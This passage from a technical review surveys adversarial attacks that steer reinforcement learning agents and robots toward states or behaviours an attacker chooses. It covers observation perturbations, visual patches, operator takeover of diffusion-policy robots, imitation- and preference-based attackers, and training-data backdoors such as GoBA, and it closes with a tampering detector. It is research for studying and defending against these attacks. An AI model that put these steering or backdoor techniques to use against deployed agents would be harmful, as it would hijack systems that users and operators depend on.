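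In Ye and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded more often when they used the states the agent actually reached. Earlier attacks on robot models computed the perturbation from a recording of the target task. Once the robot strays from the recorded path, the recorded movements may no longer be right. In one scene, three perturbations made this way reproduced the recorded actions more accurately than Ye and colleagues' perturbation did, yet all three failed when the robot ran. Their method runs the robot under the current perturbation, looks up the right action for each state it reaches, adjusts the perturbation and repeats. This raised the average success rate over five models from 46.9% to 85.2%.

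Updating the target actions accounts for only part of this gain. On one of the models, it raised the success rate from 43.6% to 58.4%, and the rate reached 89.2% when the method also concentrated on the point where the robot stopped making progress, while preserving the steps that had led there. That point matters because a robot that fails to grasp an object can't make up for it by placing it more accurately. The attacker makes the correction while preparing the perturbation, not during the final run, so the result supports the reasoning behind replanning but doesn't test it directly. Ye and colleagues note that their method helps less when the robot's own policy can't return to the task from the states the attack leads to.

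## Has an agent been led to a chosen state outside Atari?

Since 2020, researchers have steered simulated bodies, a simulated racing car and several robots towards states that an attacker chose. In the clearest case, from June 2026, human operators took control of four robots, one of them physical, by altering the robots' camera images. Many other attacks that researchers call "targeted" aim only at a broad kind of failure, or count any failed task as a success, so they are much weaker evidence of steering.

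### Simulated bodies

*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Weng et al., 2020) extended the target-state goal to MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The attacked agents controlled a fish, a walking figure, a humanoid and a cart that balances a pole. The attacker first learns a model of how the body responds to the agent's actions, then uses it to find the perturbations. This attack drove agents to unsafe states more effectively and with less effort than attacks without such a model.

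An unsafe state is an easier target than a particular Atari screen. A humanoid can fall in any direction and still end up on the ground, so the attacker doesn't need precise control. This may be why a rough model can be enough. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) steers groups of cooperating agents towards a failure state that the attacker specifies. In one test, where several agents shared control of a simulated ant, the attack worked about as well with a model trained for one pass on 200,000 samples as with one trained for 100 passes on a million. In Atari, by contrast, Lin and colleagues attributed their weaker results in Seaquest and Chopper Command to an inaccurate model.

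The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* replans at every control step, using a learned model of the robot's movements to search for a new perturbation from the observation the robot has reached. The model predicts only one step ahead, so the attacker doesn't plan a long sequence of movements.

Two other attacks pursued a target state without changing the agent's observations. Xiao and colleagues changed the physics of the environment so that a hopping robot would turn over or a car would leave the road and hit obstacles. A search guided by reinforcement learning came closer to the target state than a random search did. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) trained an adversary to lead a simulated point robot and a simulated car to the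 attacker's goal by changing the agent's actions after the policy had chosen them. Steering the car was unreliable even with this direct access to the controls. Only one of five training runs showed signs of learning when the adversary received both the state and the agent's actions, and two did when it received only the actions.

### Keeping an agent from its goal

Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Attack*, attacked agents that navigate simulated buildings to a given point. They added the same perturbation to every image, which they considered more practical than computing a new one at each step. An attacker could produce a similar effect by sticking a patch on the sensor.

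To make an ordinary universal perturbation, an attacker collects images from undisturbed runs, treats them as unrelated, and looks for a pattern that changes the agent's choice in most of them. But the pattern also changes where the agent goes, and so which images it receives. Ying and colleagues therefore ran the agent under the current pattern, adjusted the pattern using those runs, and repeated the process. One version used the agent's reward to decide which actions to discourage. The other required only a record of whether the agent had reached its goal.

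In one set of buildings, an agent with a depth sensor normally reached its goal in 92% of episodes. An ordinary universal perturbation reduced this to 44%, the reward-based version to 9% and the goal-based version to 5%. But in a smaller set of scenes, all three perturbations left the success rate at 48% or 49% when the attacker computed them from five runs. With 15 runs, the reward-based version reduced the rate to 16%, while the ordinary one still left it at 49%.

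The agents often ended up far from their goal, but the attacker had not picked where, so these results don't show that an attacker can choose where an agent goes. In principle, the same calculation could encourage the agent to reach the attacker's destination instead of discouraging it from reaching its own. Ying and colleagues did not test this, and it would probably be harder. The attacker would first need some runs that reach the chosen place by accident, because otherwise the calculation would have no successful actions to reinforce.

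### A pattern beside a racing track

In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) placed a fixed rectangular pattern on the ground beside a simulated racing track. They computed the pattern so that a passing car would end up in a state they had chosen. The car observes the pattern as part of the scene, so the attacker doesn't alter the car's input during the drive.

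The car's policy receives the last four greyscale views from above and sets the steering, acceleration and braking. The attacker looks for a pattern $\Delta o$ that keeps the car as close as possible to the target state over $T = 25$ steps:

$$\min_{\|\Delta o\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| o_t - o_{target} \right\|_2^2$$

Here $o_t$ is the view at step $t$ and $o_{target}$ is a picture of the target state. The policy chooses its action from the view with the pattern in it, but the formula compares views without the pattern, so the pattern doesn't add to the distance.

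To improve the pattern, the attacker needs to know how changing one of its pixels affects the rest of the drive. The change alters the policy's input and therefore the steering, which affects the car's position at the next step. That position determines the next view and where the pattern appears in it. Buddareddygari and colleagues made every part of this process differentiable, including a learned model of the environment, so they could backpropagate from the distance to the target, through the model and the policy, to the pattern.

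One fixed pattern on the ground can produce 25 different actions because the car moves past it. At each step, the pattern appears in a different part of the view and at a different angle, so the policy receives a different input.

They trained the model on drives in which they added random noise to the trained policy's actions. This gave it examples of a car leaving the road, which a good driver would rarely provide. During the optimisation, the simulator supplied the true view after every step, so the model had to predict only one step at a time and its errors couldn't build up as they can in a 40-step Atari plan. The simulator restarted the same drive in every round, so the attacker prepared each pattern for one situation.

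### Three drives

Buddareddygari and colleagues tested the attack in three scenarios, in which the undisturbed car would go straight, turn left or turn right. For comparison, they ran ten drives with random patterns in each scenario. They measured how much the patterns changed the car's actions (as a mean squared difference) and its total reward:

| Undisturbed car | Action change, random | Action change, computed | Reward, random | Reward, computed |
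|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0% | −17.7% |
| Turns left | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0% | −32.3% |
| Turns right | 0.046 | 0.062 | −10.7% | −32.2% |

These numbers show that the computed patterns disrupt the driving more than random ones, but they don't measure how close the car came to the target. The change in actions is a particularly poor indicator, because the random patterns in the left turn changed the actions more than the computed pattern did in the right turn, yet didn't reduce the car's reward.

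The evidence for steering is the plotted paths and the final pictures. With random patterns, the car stayed close to its usual path. With the computed patterns, it left that path and approximately reached the target place in all three scenarios, although its orientation did not match exactly. On the straight road, for example, the target picture shows the car completely off the right side of the road, but the attacked car turned right and ended only partly off the road.

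The experiment includes an undisturbed agent and a random disturbance, the two controls missing from the 2017 Atari tests. They make it fairly convincing that the computed pattern caused the car to go where it did. But Buddareddygari and colleagues tested only three scenarios with one target each and set no threshold for success, so there is no success rate to compare with the 70% in Atari.

The pattern was also conspicuous, since its limit, $\epsilon = 0.9$, allowed almost the full range of brightness. With a limit of 0.1, the remaining distance to the target on the straight road was 0.090, compared with 0.076 at 0.9. The difference looks small partly because the formula adds up the distance at every step, and the car can't be in the target state from the start, so even a perfect attack would have a distance above zero.

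The attack works only while the car can see the pattern. When Buddareddygari and colleagues extended the attack from 25 to 30 steps, the distance rose slightly to 0.078 because the pattern left the car's view before the end. Moving the pattern away from the road until it was partly out of view also weakened the attack, but moving it closer to the road did not. The researchers tested the attack only in the simulator and needed the complete policy to compute the pattern.

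### One pattern or one action at a time

Lin and colleagues' planner doesn't use the victim's policy, so it may choose a route that depends on an action the policy will hardly ever take. Buddareddygari and colleagues search for a pattern instead of a sequence of actions, and they test every candidate on the victim's policy, so they consider only drives that the policy would produce.

Their formula also counts the distance at every step, not just the last one, so delay has a cost.

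The attacker computes the whole pattern before the drive, so there is no need to plan between two decisions. But the pattern is fixed, so the attacker can't adjust it if the car skids or starts at a different speed, as an attacker who replans could. A gradient search can also get stuck on a mediocre pattern, because it improves one candidate in small steps instead of comparing thousands of different routes.

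### Collisions at an intersection

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) kept the two layers of the enchanting attack but replaced the planner with a second reinforcement learning agent. This adversary earns a reward only when the victim's car collides. At each step, it picks a target acceleration for the car, and a gradient method then perturbs the observation to bring the victim's choice close to that target. The adversary learns from experience which accelerations lead to a crash several steps later, so it doesn't need to search for a plan during the drive.

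The car had to turn left across oncoming traffic in a simulator. Its observation was a list of numbers, including its own speed and the distances to the six nearest vehicles, and the attacker could change each number by a small amount $\epsilon$. Fan and colleagues tested agents trained with three standard algorithms and measured how often they collided in 200 episodes:

| Agent | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.03$ | $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
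|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 58.7% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| SAC | 0% | 0.6% | 64.6% | 93.5% |
| TD3 | 22.3% | 34.4% | 45.3% | 76.5% |

The PPO and SAC agents never crashed without interference, so the attack caused their collisions. The result is close to Lin and colleagues' untested example of a self-driving car led into an obstacle. But the adversary earns the same reward for any collision, so it can't be used to make the agent hit a particular vehicle at a particular place.

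The TD3 agent's results show why an experimenter should count collisions separately from other failures. At $\epsilon = 0.03$, the agent completed the turn in 3.4% of episodes and crashed in 45.3%. In about half the episodes, it neither reached its lane nor hit anything. Counting every failed turn as a success for the attacker would have put the attack's success rate at almost 97%.

### Taking over a robot

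In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) let a person steer diffusion policies, which plan a robot's next movements by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in several steps, guided by camera images. These policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from a reward, so they are not strictly reinforcement learning agents. The attack doesn't depend on this difference, because it only has to change how a trained network responds to an image.

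Earlier attacks had mostly tried to make such policies fail. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested universal perturbations on five kinds of imitation learning. When the attacker had full access to the victim policy, the perturbations cut the average success rate by at least 65% in every task and with every method. Diffusion policies were among the more resistant. The attack gave no control over what the robot did when it failed.

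Yin and colleagues prepared four image patches for each robot. Each patch pushes the robot's planned movements in one direction, such as left or forward, across many different scenes. During an attack, the operator watches the robot and holds down a key to insert the patch for the desired direction into its camera images. When the operator releases the key, the robot returns to its own task.

Four researchers acted as operators. In each trial, they had to bring the robot to a target that only they could see and that differed from the robot's own goal. Each of them made ten attempts per task:

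| Task | Patch pushes the right way | Operator reaches the target | Target-policy matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 98.5–99.2% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Delivering a package by drone (simulated) | 99.5–100% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Driving through rooms (simulated) | 65.8–70.3% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Driving along a corridor (physical robot) | 74.5–97.3% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

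The second column gives the range over three versions of each policy, which differ in how they generate movements. The robots completed their own tasks in every clean trial. With 40 successes in 40 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 91% to 100%.

In the third task, which is the most informative, the patches pushed the planned movement in the intended direction only about two thirds of the time. A random disturbance would do so about half the time. If all pushes were equally strong and 70% went the right way, ten pushes would on average move the robot as far toward the target as four pushes that all went the right way. That success rate would be useless for a fixed plan that needs ten correct moves in a row, but an operator who watches the robot can keep pushing until it reaches the target.

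### Why matching a target policy failed

The comparison method, target-policy matching, is meant to make the robot behave as if its goal were somewhere else. The attacker finds the movements the robot's policy would produce if the goal had moved, then computes a patch that produces those movements in the original scene.

The 0 of 40 result is weaker evidence against other targeted attacks than it appears. In the block-pushing task, Yin and colleagues moved the goal in four directions and let the robot act without any patch. The robot failed all 40 trials, and its movements were almost the same wherever the goal was, because the policy had learned to push the block to one fixed place. The attacker was therefore trying to copy actions that contained hardly any information about the new target, and even a perfect copy would have failed.

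A fairer comparison would have been a planner that works out the right movements for the new target, or a program that switches between the same four patches. Either would help separate the effect of the patches from that of the human operator.

### With and without live correction

A second experiment separates part of that effect. Yin and colleagues used the same patches in the block-pushing task and changed only how they applied them. In one condition, a single patch stayed in place for all 150 steps. In the other, an operator could switch patches or turn them off. They measured how far the robot's agent drifted from a straight line, for example up or down under the command "right".

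The drift grew quickly with a fixed patch but stayed low in all four directions with live correction. Each direction had ten pairs of trials, and a paired statistical test found the difference significant in every direction ($p < 0.02$).

A patch that pushes the agent mainly to the right may also push it slightly upwards, and these small errors build up from step to step. Each error also moves the agent to a different position, where the same patch may have a different effect. The operator notices the drift and cancels it with another patch.

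However, the fixed condition holds one patch throughout, whereas a planner could prepare a sequence of patches that allows for the expected drift. The experiment shows that feedback helps a great deal compared with no plan at all, but not how much it would add to a good plan.

### What the takeover required

The attacker needed a complete copy of the policy to prepare the patches, but did not need to compute anything during the attack. The attacker also had to insert the patches directly into the video stream. Even with the physical robot, software inserted the patch between the camera and the policy, and nobody tried placing a printed patch in the corridor.

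Each patch covered 25% of the image and could change a pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, about 36 times the limit of 0.007 in the Atari experiments. A person watching the altered video would notice the patch. In the block-pushing task, patches that covered 11% of the image still pushed the agent in the intended direction 94% of the time, but the operator struggled to complete the task with them. Patches that covered 2.8% had too weak an effect to control the agent.

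The attack also needs a human operator throughout. The operator uses their own judgement to do what the prediction model and planner do in the enchanting attack. A program might do the same job if given the robot's position, but Yin and colleagues did not test one.

### Does the enchanting attack lack real-time intervention?

In a table comparing their attack with earlier ones, Yin and colleagues mark the enchanting attack as lacking real-time intervention. This is wrong by their own definition. They define real-time intervention as choosing each command from the current state, instead of committing to a fixed sequence, so that the attacker can correct deviations. The attacker in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* also does this, by replanning after every step.

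The entry is easier to defend if "real-time" refers to speed. The attacker could pause the Atari emulator during the search, but could not pause a moving robot. The physical robot's policy ran eight times a second, and the operators could keep up because their patches were ready beforehand. On this reading, Yin and colleagues added speed to a kind of attack that already used feedback in 2017.

The table also marks the enchanting attack as lacking a "composable action vocabulary", meaning a set of commands that the attacker can combine freely. This is only partly fair, because Lin and colleagues' attacker can aim for any of the game's actions in any order, although it has to compute a new perturbation each time instead of reusing a prepared one.

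### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models can perform many tasks, which gives an attacker more behaviours to exploit. In November 2025, *AttackVLA* reported that no existing attack steered these models through a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. The patches of Ye and colleagues, published in October 2026, come closest to an enchanting attack on these models, since they redirect the robot to a different task chosen by the attacker.

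*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that its natural-looking patches succeed in 79.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the attacker's access and on the images used to prepare them. But the same table gives a rate of 23.5% for a robot with no patch in view, and 39.5% for one with an ordinary, harmless patch. The measure therefore appears to count failed tasks, not how often the robot performed the attacker's target action. In the paper's main illustration, the patch makes the arm stall, which is an action the attacker chose but hardly counts as reaching a chosen state.

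*VLA-Hijack* (2026) explicitly measures its attack by how often the robot fails. In simulation, its patches led to an average failure rate of about 62% when transferred from one model to others. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes object textures that are also meant to make a robot fail at long tasks. These attacks show that a robot's behaviour is easy to disturb, but they don't show that an attacker can choose what it does next.

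Attackers who can tamper with the training data have more control. *TMT* (2026) illustrates a backdoor called GoBA on a robot that should put soup and tomato sauce into a basket. When the attacker's object, a "toxic box", is in the scene, the robot picks it up and carries it away instead. The robot still moves smoothly and purposefully, so it is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a similar backdoor on a physical robot arm. For each of four tasks, the attacker added two altered demonstrations to 200 clean ones. The signal was an extra blue cup in the scene, which the robot was supposed to place on a white plate while leaving the objects of its real task alone. It did so in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%). In another 26, it carried out neither the attacker's task nor the user's, so it failed to do what the user had asked in 72 trials overall.

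## Can an attacker impose a whole behaviour instead of an end state?

In simulation, researchers have made agents pursue a different reward, copy another policy and do the opposite of their trained task, all by altering what the agents observe. A target state can't specify these goals because it fixes only where the agent is after $H$ steps.

A target state doesn't specify how the agent gets there. An attacker who wants a car to approach a junction slowly can't specify that with a picture of the car at the junction. A target state also doesn't specify what happens afterwards. Once the attack ends, the agent returns to its own task, and the car may drive on. Other goals have no final state, such as making a Pong agent aim every ball at the same spot.

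An attacker could chain several enchanting attacks, using a series of target pictures as waypoints. But the attacker would have to know in advance what each picture should look like, including details that don't matter.

### A reward as the goal

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) gave the attacker its own reward. The victims were DQN agents trained to win at Pong. The attacker earned a reward of one whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the opponent was there to return it.

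Their attack has no planner. A second neural network receives the observation $x$ and outputs a perturbation $g_\theta(x)$, so the victim's Q-values become

$$Q_\phi(x + g_\theta(x))$$

Tretschk and colleagues treated the two networks as one DQN and trained it as usual on the centre reward, but froze the victim's weights $\phi$ and adjusted only the attacking network's weights $\theta$. Because Q-values estimate future reward, the attacking network can learn perturbations that bring reward many steps later. The training gradient passes through the victim, so the attacker needs white-box access to it during training. During play, the attacking network produces each perturbation in one pass.

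They attacked eight agents and let each play 40,000 frames from five starting points. Without interference, the agents hit the centre about 100 times by accident. Agents trained from scratch on the centre reward did far better, and the attacked agents matched them. These comparisons provide a baseline without an attack and a target for a successful one, which the 2017 steering tests did not.

The perturbations were fairly large. The maximum allowed change was about 0.017 per pixel, or 4.3 grey levels, when spread evenly over all four frames. Tretschk and colleagues consider such changes visible but too slight to bother a human player.

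The researchers also tried a simpler baseline that separates choosing an action from forcing it, as Lin and colleagues did. A DQN trained on the centre reward picked the target action, and they used the fast gradient sign method to try to make the agent take it. The forcing worked 49% to 61% of the time on three ready-made agents from OpenAI, and 86% to 95% of the time on five agents they had trained themselves. On their own agents, the baseline earned about as many centre points as the attacking network. On the OpenAI agents, it earned far fewer, while the attacking network still succeeded.

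Tretschk and colleagues suspect that training made the OpenAI agents more robust. Those agents had trained on 200 million frames, compared with 80 million for the other agents, and their share of random actions had fallen to 1% instead of 10%. Because both factors differed, the experiment can't show which one mattered.

The attacking network may have another advantage over the baseline. It is rewarded only for what the victim actually does, so it can learn to rely on actions that it can force. The baseline picks the best action for the centre reward even if the perturbation can't make the victim take it. The planner in the enchanting attack has the same weakness.

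The experiment covers one game and one alternative reward, and that reward suits the victims' existing skills. An agent that aims for the centre still has to reach the ball and return it. Making a Pong agent do something unrelated to returning the ball could be harder.

### A policy as the goal

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, made an agent follow another policy. The attacker prepares one perturbation, or mask, for each action. The mask $\delta_a$ should make the victim take action $a$ whatever the screen shows, so the attacker looks for the one that works best on average over many recorded observations:

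$$\max_{\delta_a} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid o_t + \delta_a,\, o_{1:t-1})\right] \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta_a\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

Here $o_t$ is the newest frame and $o_{1:t-1}$ are the earlier ones, which the attacker does not change. An extra penalty keeps the masks small. Hussenot and colleagues computed the masks from 10,000 frames of the victim's undisturbed play.

During the attack, the attacker runs the target policy on the game to get an action, then adds the mask for that action to the newest frame. This requires no gradient computation, and the attacker doesn't need to change the agent's memory.

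To test whether the victim adopted the other policy's behaviour, Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN agents using a target that plays better, an agent trained with the stronger Rainbow algorithm. If an attacked DQN agent scores as highly as the Rainbow agent, the attack has probably made it play like Rainbow, since random disturbance would hardly improve its score.

In Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, the masks forced more than 99% of the target actions, and the attacked agents reached Rainbow's score, when the limit on the change to each pixel was at least 0.04, or about ten grey levels. A fast gradient sign attack on the newest frame forced at most about 75% of the actions in Space Invaders and did not bring the agent up to Rainbow's score in any of the three games.

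With weaker masks, the victim took the target action 85% of the time but still scored lower than Rainbow. Yin and colleagues' operators succeeded at one task with less reliable pushes, probably because their robot could make up for a wrong movement, whereas a wrong move in an Atari game can lose the player a life.

Hussenot and colleagues also attacked a DQN with random weights, which had never learned to play. The masks made it follow Rainbow too, so the skill came entirely from the target policy. Ye and colleagues' attack on robot models instead triggers a task that the robot can already perform.

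In its main form, CopyCAT needs the victim's weights. In a preliminary test on Air Raid, Hussenot and colleagues computed 100 candidate masks per action on four substitute agents and queried the victim to select the best. These masks worked, but less well than those computed with the victim's weights. The method also relies on a short list of actions. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* that preparing a mask for every action takes a lot of computation when there are many actions or when they are continuous.

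### The victim as part of the environment

Yamabe and colleagues developed the Behavior Imitation Attack, which doesn't need the victim's gradients. It relies on a change of viewpoint. Suppose the true state is $s$ and the attacker shows the victim a false state $\hat s$. The victim then picks an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \hat s)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. Adding up over the actions gives the probability of each new state:

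$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The victim's policy now appears only in the rule that determines the next state. For the attacker, showing $\hat s$ is an action, and the victim and the game together are the environment that responds to it.

In the corridor from the planning example, suppose a certain false observation makes the agent go right 90% of the time. For the attacker, showing this observation at cell 0 is an action that leads to cell +1 with 90% probability and to cell −1 with 10% probability. The attacker can learn these probabilities by trying the action repeatedly, without knowing anything about the network, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker.

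The argument requires the victim's policy to stay fixed, because otherwise the same false observation could have different effects at different times. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise treats the attacker's problem as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward the attacker chooses.

Yamabe and colleagues' attacker learns from recordings of the desired behaviour instead of a hand-written reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state and action came from the attacked victim rather than the recordings. The attacker's reward is $-\log D(s,a)$, which rises as the victim's behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the recordings. Another version compares only successive states, so the attacker doesn't need to know which actions the victim took. Both versions still require running the victim many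 times with altered observations, and training took about six hours on a data-centre GPU.

The main test used Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. Each victim had learned one task, and the attacker tried to make it do the opposite, such as opening a window instead of closing it. The observations were lists of numbers, and the attacker could change each by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows how often the victim completed the attacker's task in 50 episodes:

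| Attacker's task | Learned from recordings | Learned from a reward (SA-RL) | Gradient attack at each step | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 72% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Open window | 12% | 6% | 8% | 0% |
| Close drawer | 100% | 100% | 68% | 22% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Close faucet | 68% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Open faucet | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Press handle | 100% | 98% | 16% | 2% |
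| Pull handle | 100% | 92% | 6% | 0% |
| Lock door | 50% | 46% | 4% | 0% |
| Unlock door | 64% | 68% | 0% | 0% |

The attacker that learned from recordings succeeded in 58% of episodes on average, the same as SA-RL, an earlier method that requires a reward for the attacker's task. The version that saw only states averaged 55%. Twenty recorded episodes were enough for these results, and four worked almost as well.

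The gradient attack averaged only 11%, even though it had full access to the victim and to a policy for the attacker's task. It tried to match that policy's action at each step separately, and Yamabe and colleagues found that it often couldn't come close within the permitted change. An attacker trained on whole episodes can look for another way to complete the task.

No victim opened the drawer under any method, and few opened the window. Yamabe and colleagues attribute these results to how much the required movements differ from the victim's own.

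The attack is also much weaker on images. In MiniGrid, where an agent walks through a small grid to a goal, the researchers tried to make poorly trained victims act like good ones. When the victims observed coordinates, the attack raised their scores from about 0.45 to at least 0.94, close to the maximum. When they observed images, it raised their scores only from about 0.38 to 0.48. A white-box attack, which can use the victim's gradients, reached at least 0.92 on the same images. Without gradients, the attacker has to learn by trial and error how to change every pixel, so this result gives little reason to expect the attack to work on Atari screens.

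Imitation can also make the attacker interfere when it doesn't need to. On two of three simulated walking robots, an attacker trained with a reward for moving right did better than one trained to imitate recordings of a fast runner. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the imitating attacker disturbed the victim's gait by correcting its movements even when the victim was already going the right way.

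### A human preference as the goal

Some behaviours are easy to recognise but hard to describe with a reward or demonstrate. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, let the attacker specify the goal by comparing pairs of short clips and saying which is closer to the desired behaviour. A reward model learns from these comparisons. If $R(\sigma)$ is the total reward it gives to clip $\sigma$, the predicted probability that the attacker prefers clip 0 to clip 1 is

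$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^0)}}{e^{R(\sigma^0)} + e^{R(\sigma^1)}}$$

If the first clip's rewards total 2 and the second's total 1, for example, the model predicts a 73% chance that the attacker prefers the first clip. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the attacker's answers.

RAT trains three more parts together. An intention policy learns to earn the predicted reward by acting directly in the environment. An adversary learns to perturb the victim's observations so that the victim's actions resemble those of the intention policy. A weighting function sets how much each state counts in the adversary's training. The adversary's gradient passes through the victim, so this attack needs white-box access.

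Bai and colleagues tested RAT on robot arms in Meta-World. In one scenario, the arm had to bring an object to within 5 centimetres of a place far from its intended target. In the other, it had to do the opposite of its trained task. These are the average success rates over eight tasks in each scenario:

| Scenario | RAT | SA-RL, same preferences | SA-RL, true reward | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
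| Chosen place | 85% | 13% | 63% | 0% |
| Opposite task | 91% | 14% | 24% | 1% |

Results varied widely around the averages. In the window-closing task of the first scenario, RAT succeeded 72.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. These results don't show that RAT is better than the Behavior Imitation Attack, because the victims, the permitted changes and the attacker's access all differed.

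In these tests, a program supplied the preferences instead of people. It compared the clips using the true reward for the attacker's task and always answered correctly. It gave between 1,000 and 9,000 answers per task, depending on difficulty. In one task, raising the number of answers from 3,000 to 9,000 increased the success rate from 66% to 97%. Human answers would contain mistakes, and these results don't show how many the method can tolerate.

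The intention policy matters most. Without it, the attack's success rate in four tasks fell from 81–99% to 0–22%. Removing the weighting function had much less effect, and in one task the attack did slightly better without it.

Bai and colleagues also attacked Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recorded behaviour by predicting sequences of actions. Under attack, a simulated cheetah ran backwards and did a kind of push-up, and a two-legged walker balanced on one foot and appeared to dance. No single end state can capture these behaviours, but the evidence for them consists of pictures and videos, without success rates.

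### Is the enchanting attack a special case?

Tretschk and colleagues argue that a reward is more flexible than a target state and can encode one. This is correct as a matter of definition. To reproduce Lin and colleagues' goal, the attacker's reward can be zero until the deadline and then depend on the distance $D$ to the target state:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -D(s_g, s_t) & \text{if } t = H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

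Without discounting, the attacker gets the most reward by bringing the agent as close as possible to $s_g$ at step $H$. It has to know how many steps remain, because the best action on the same screen may differ between 30 steps left and three.

A reward that arrives only at the end gives the attacker little guidance during training. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a reward that also recognises progress. Their attacker, which alters a simulated robot's actions instead of its observations, earns $d_{t-1} - d_t$ at each step, where $d_t$ is the distance left to the goal. Over $T$ steps, the intermediate distances cancel out:

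$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (d_{t-1} - d_t) = d_0 - d_T$$

The total for this part of the reward depends only on where the robot starts and ends, so it doesn't favour any route. Lee and colleagues also give 1 point on arrival and deduct 1 if the robot reaches its own goal. The distance still has to be informative, and pixel distance in Pong often isn't.

Hussenot and colleagues' similar argument for policies also holds. The planner in the enchanting attack is itself a policy, since it returns an action for every situation. An attacker could use it as CopyCAT's target policy and force each action with a prepared mask. The attacker would then skip the slow search for a perturbation but would still have to search for a plan. Hussenot and colleagues did not test this combination.

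A target policy is useful only if it leads where the attacker wants, which was the problem with target-policy matching in Yin and colleagues' block-pushing task.

Yamabe and colleagues treat enchanting attacks as a separate category and place Tretschk and colleagues' attack in it. This placement doesn't fit the Pong experiment, in which the attacker earned points for repeated hits and never specified a final state.

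None of these researchers repeated the 2017 test with a trained attacker, so there is no direct comparison with the planner. RAT's first scenario comes closest, because success depends on an object's final position. It is better evidence of steering than the Atari experiments, since it has a clear tolerance of 5 centimetres and random noise, used as a control, never succeeded. But the goal is the position of one object, which is easier to match than a complete screen.

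### What a new goal costs

The more expressive goals usually require more preparation:

| Goal | What the attacker supplies | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| State (enchanting attack) | A picture of the end state | A new search |
| Reward (Tretschk and colleagues) | A score for each step | Training a new attacker |
| Policy (CopyCAT) | A policy that behaves as desired | A new target policy, with the same masks |
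| Recorded behaviour (Yamabe and colleagues) | About 4 to 20 episodes | New recordings and a new attacker |
| Preference (RAT) | 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons | New comparisons and a new attacker |

Once Lin and colleagues' attacker has a prediction model for a game, it can switch to a new target picture without further training. An attacker trained to make a Pong agent aim for the centre needs more training before it can make the agent aim for the top corner. However, the trained attacker needs very little computation during play, while Lin and colleagues' attacker has to search again before every decision.

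Training on many goals at once could save some of this effort. Lee and colleagues give their attacker the robot's distance from the attacker's goal and draw a new goal whenever the robot reaches that goal or its own. The same trained attacker can therefore pursue goals it was not trained on. In the easiest test, a simple point-shaped robot reached the attacker's goals about 11 times per 1,000 steps and its own less than once. A simulated car reached the attacker's goals 5.5 times and its own 4.7 times, so the attacker had much less control over it.

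## Can an agent notice or resist being steered?

An enchanting attack works only if the agent takes actions it would not have taken had it seen the true screen. In a second 2017 paper, three of the researchers who developed the attack used this fact to detect tampering.

### Comparing the received frame with a predicted one

The detector of Lin, Liu and colleagues uses the same kind of frame prediction network as the enchanting attack, but only to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy then runs twice, once on the predicted frame $\hat x_t$ and once on the received frame $x_t$. The detector raises an alarm if the two sets of action probabilities differ too much:

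$$\left\| \pi(\cdot \mid \hat x_t) - \pi(\cdot \mid x_t) \right\|_1 > \eta$$

The left side is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and $\eta$ is a threshold. Suppose the probabilities of "up", "down" and "stay" are 70%, 20% and 10% for the predicted frame, and 10%, 80% and 10% for the received frame. The distance is 1.2, out of a maximum of 2. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead of the received one.

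The earlier frames may also contain perturbations, but Lin, Liu and colleagues argue that these have little effect on the prediction network because the attacker computed them to fool the policy.

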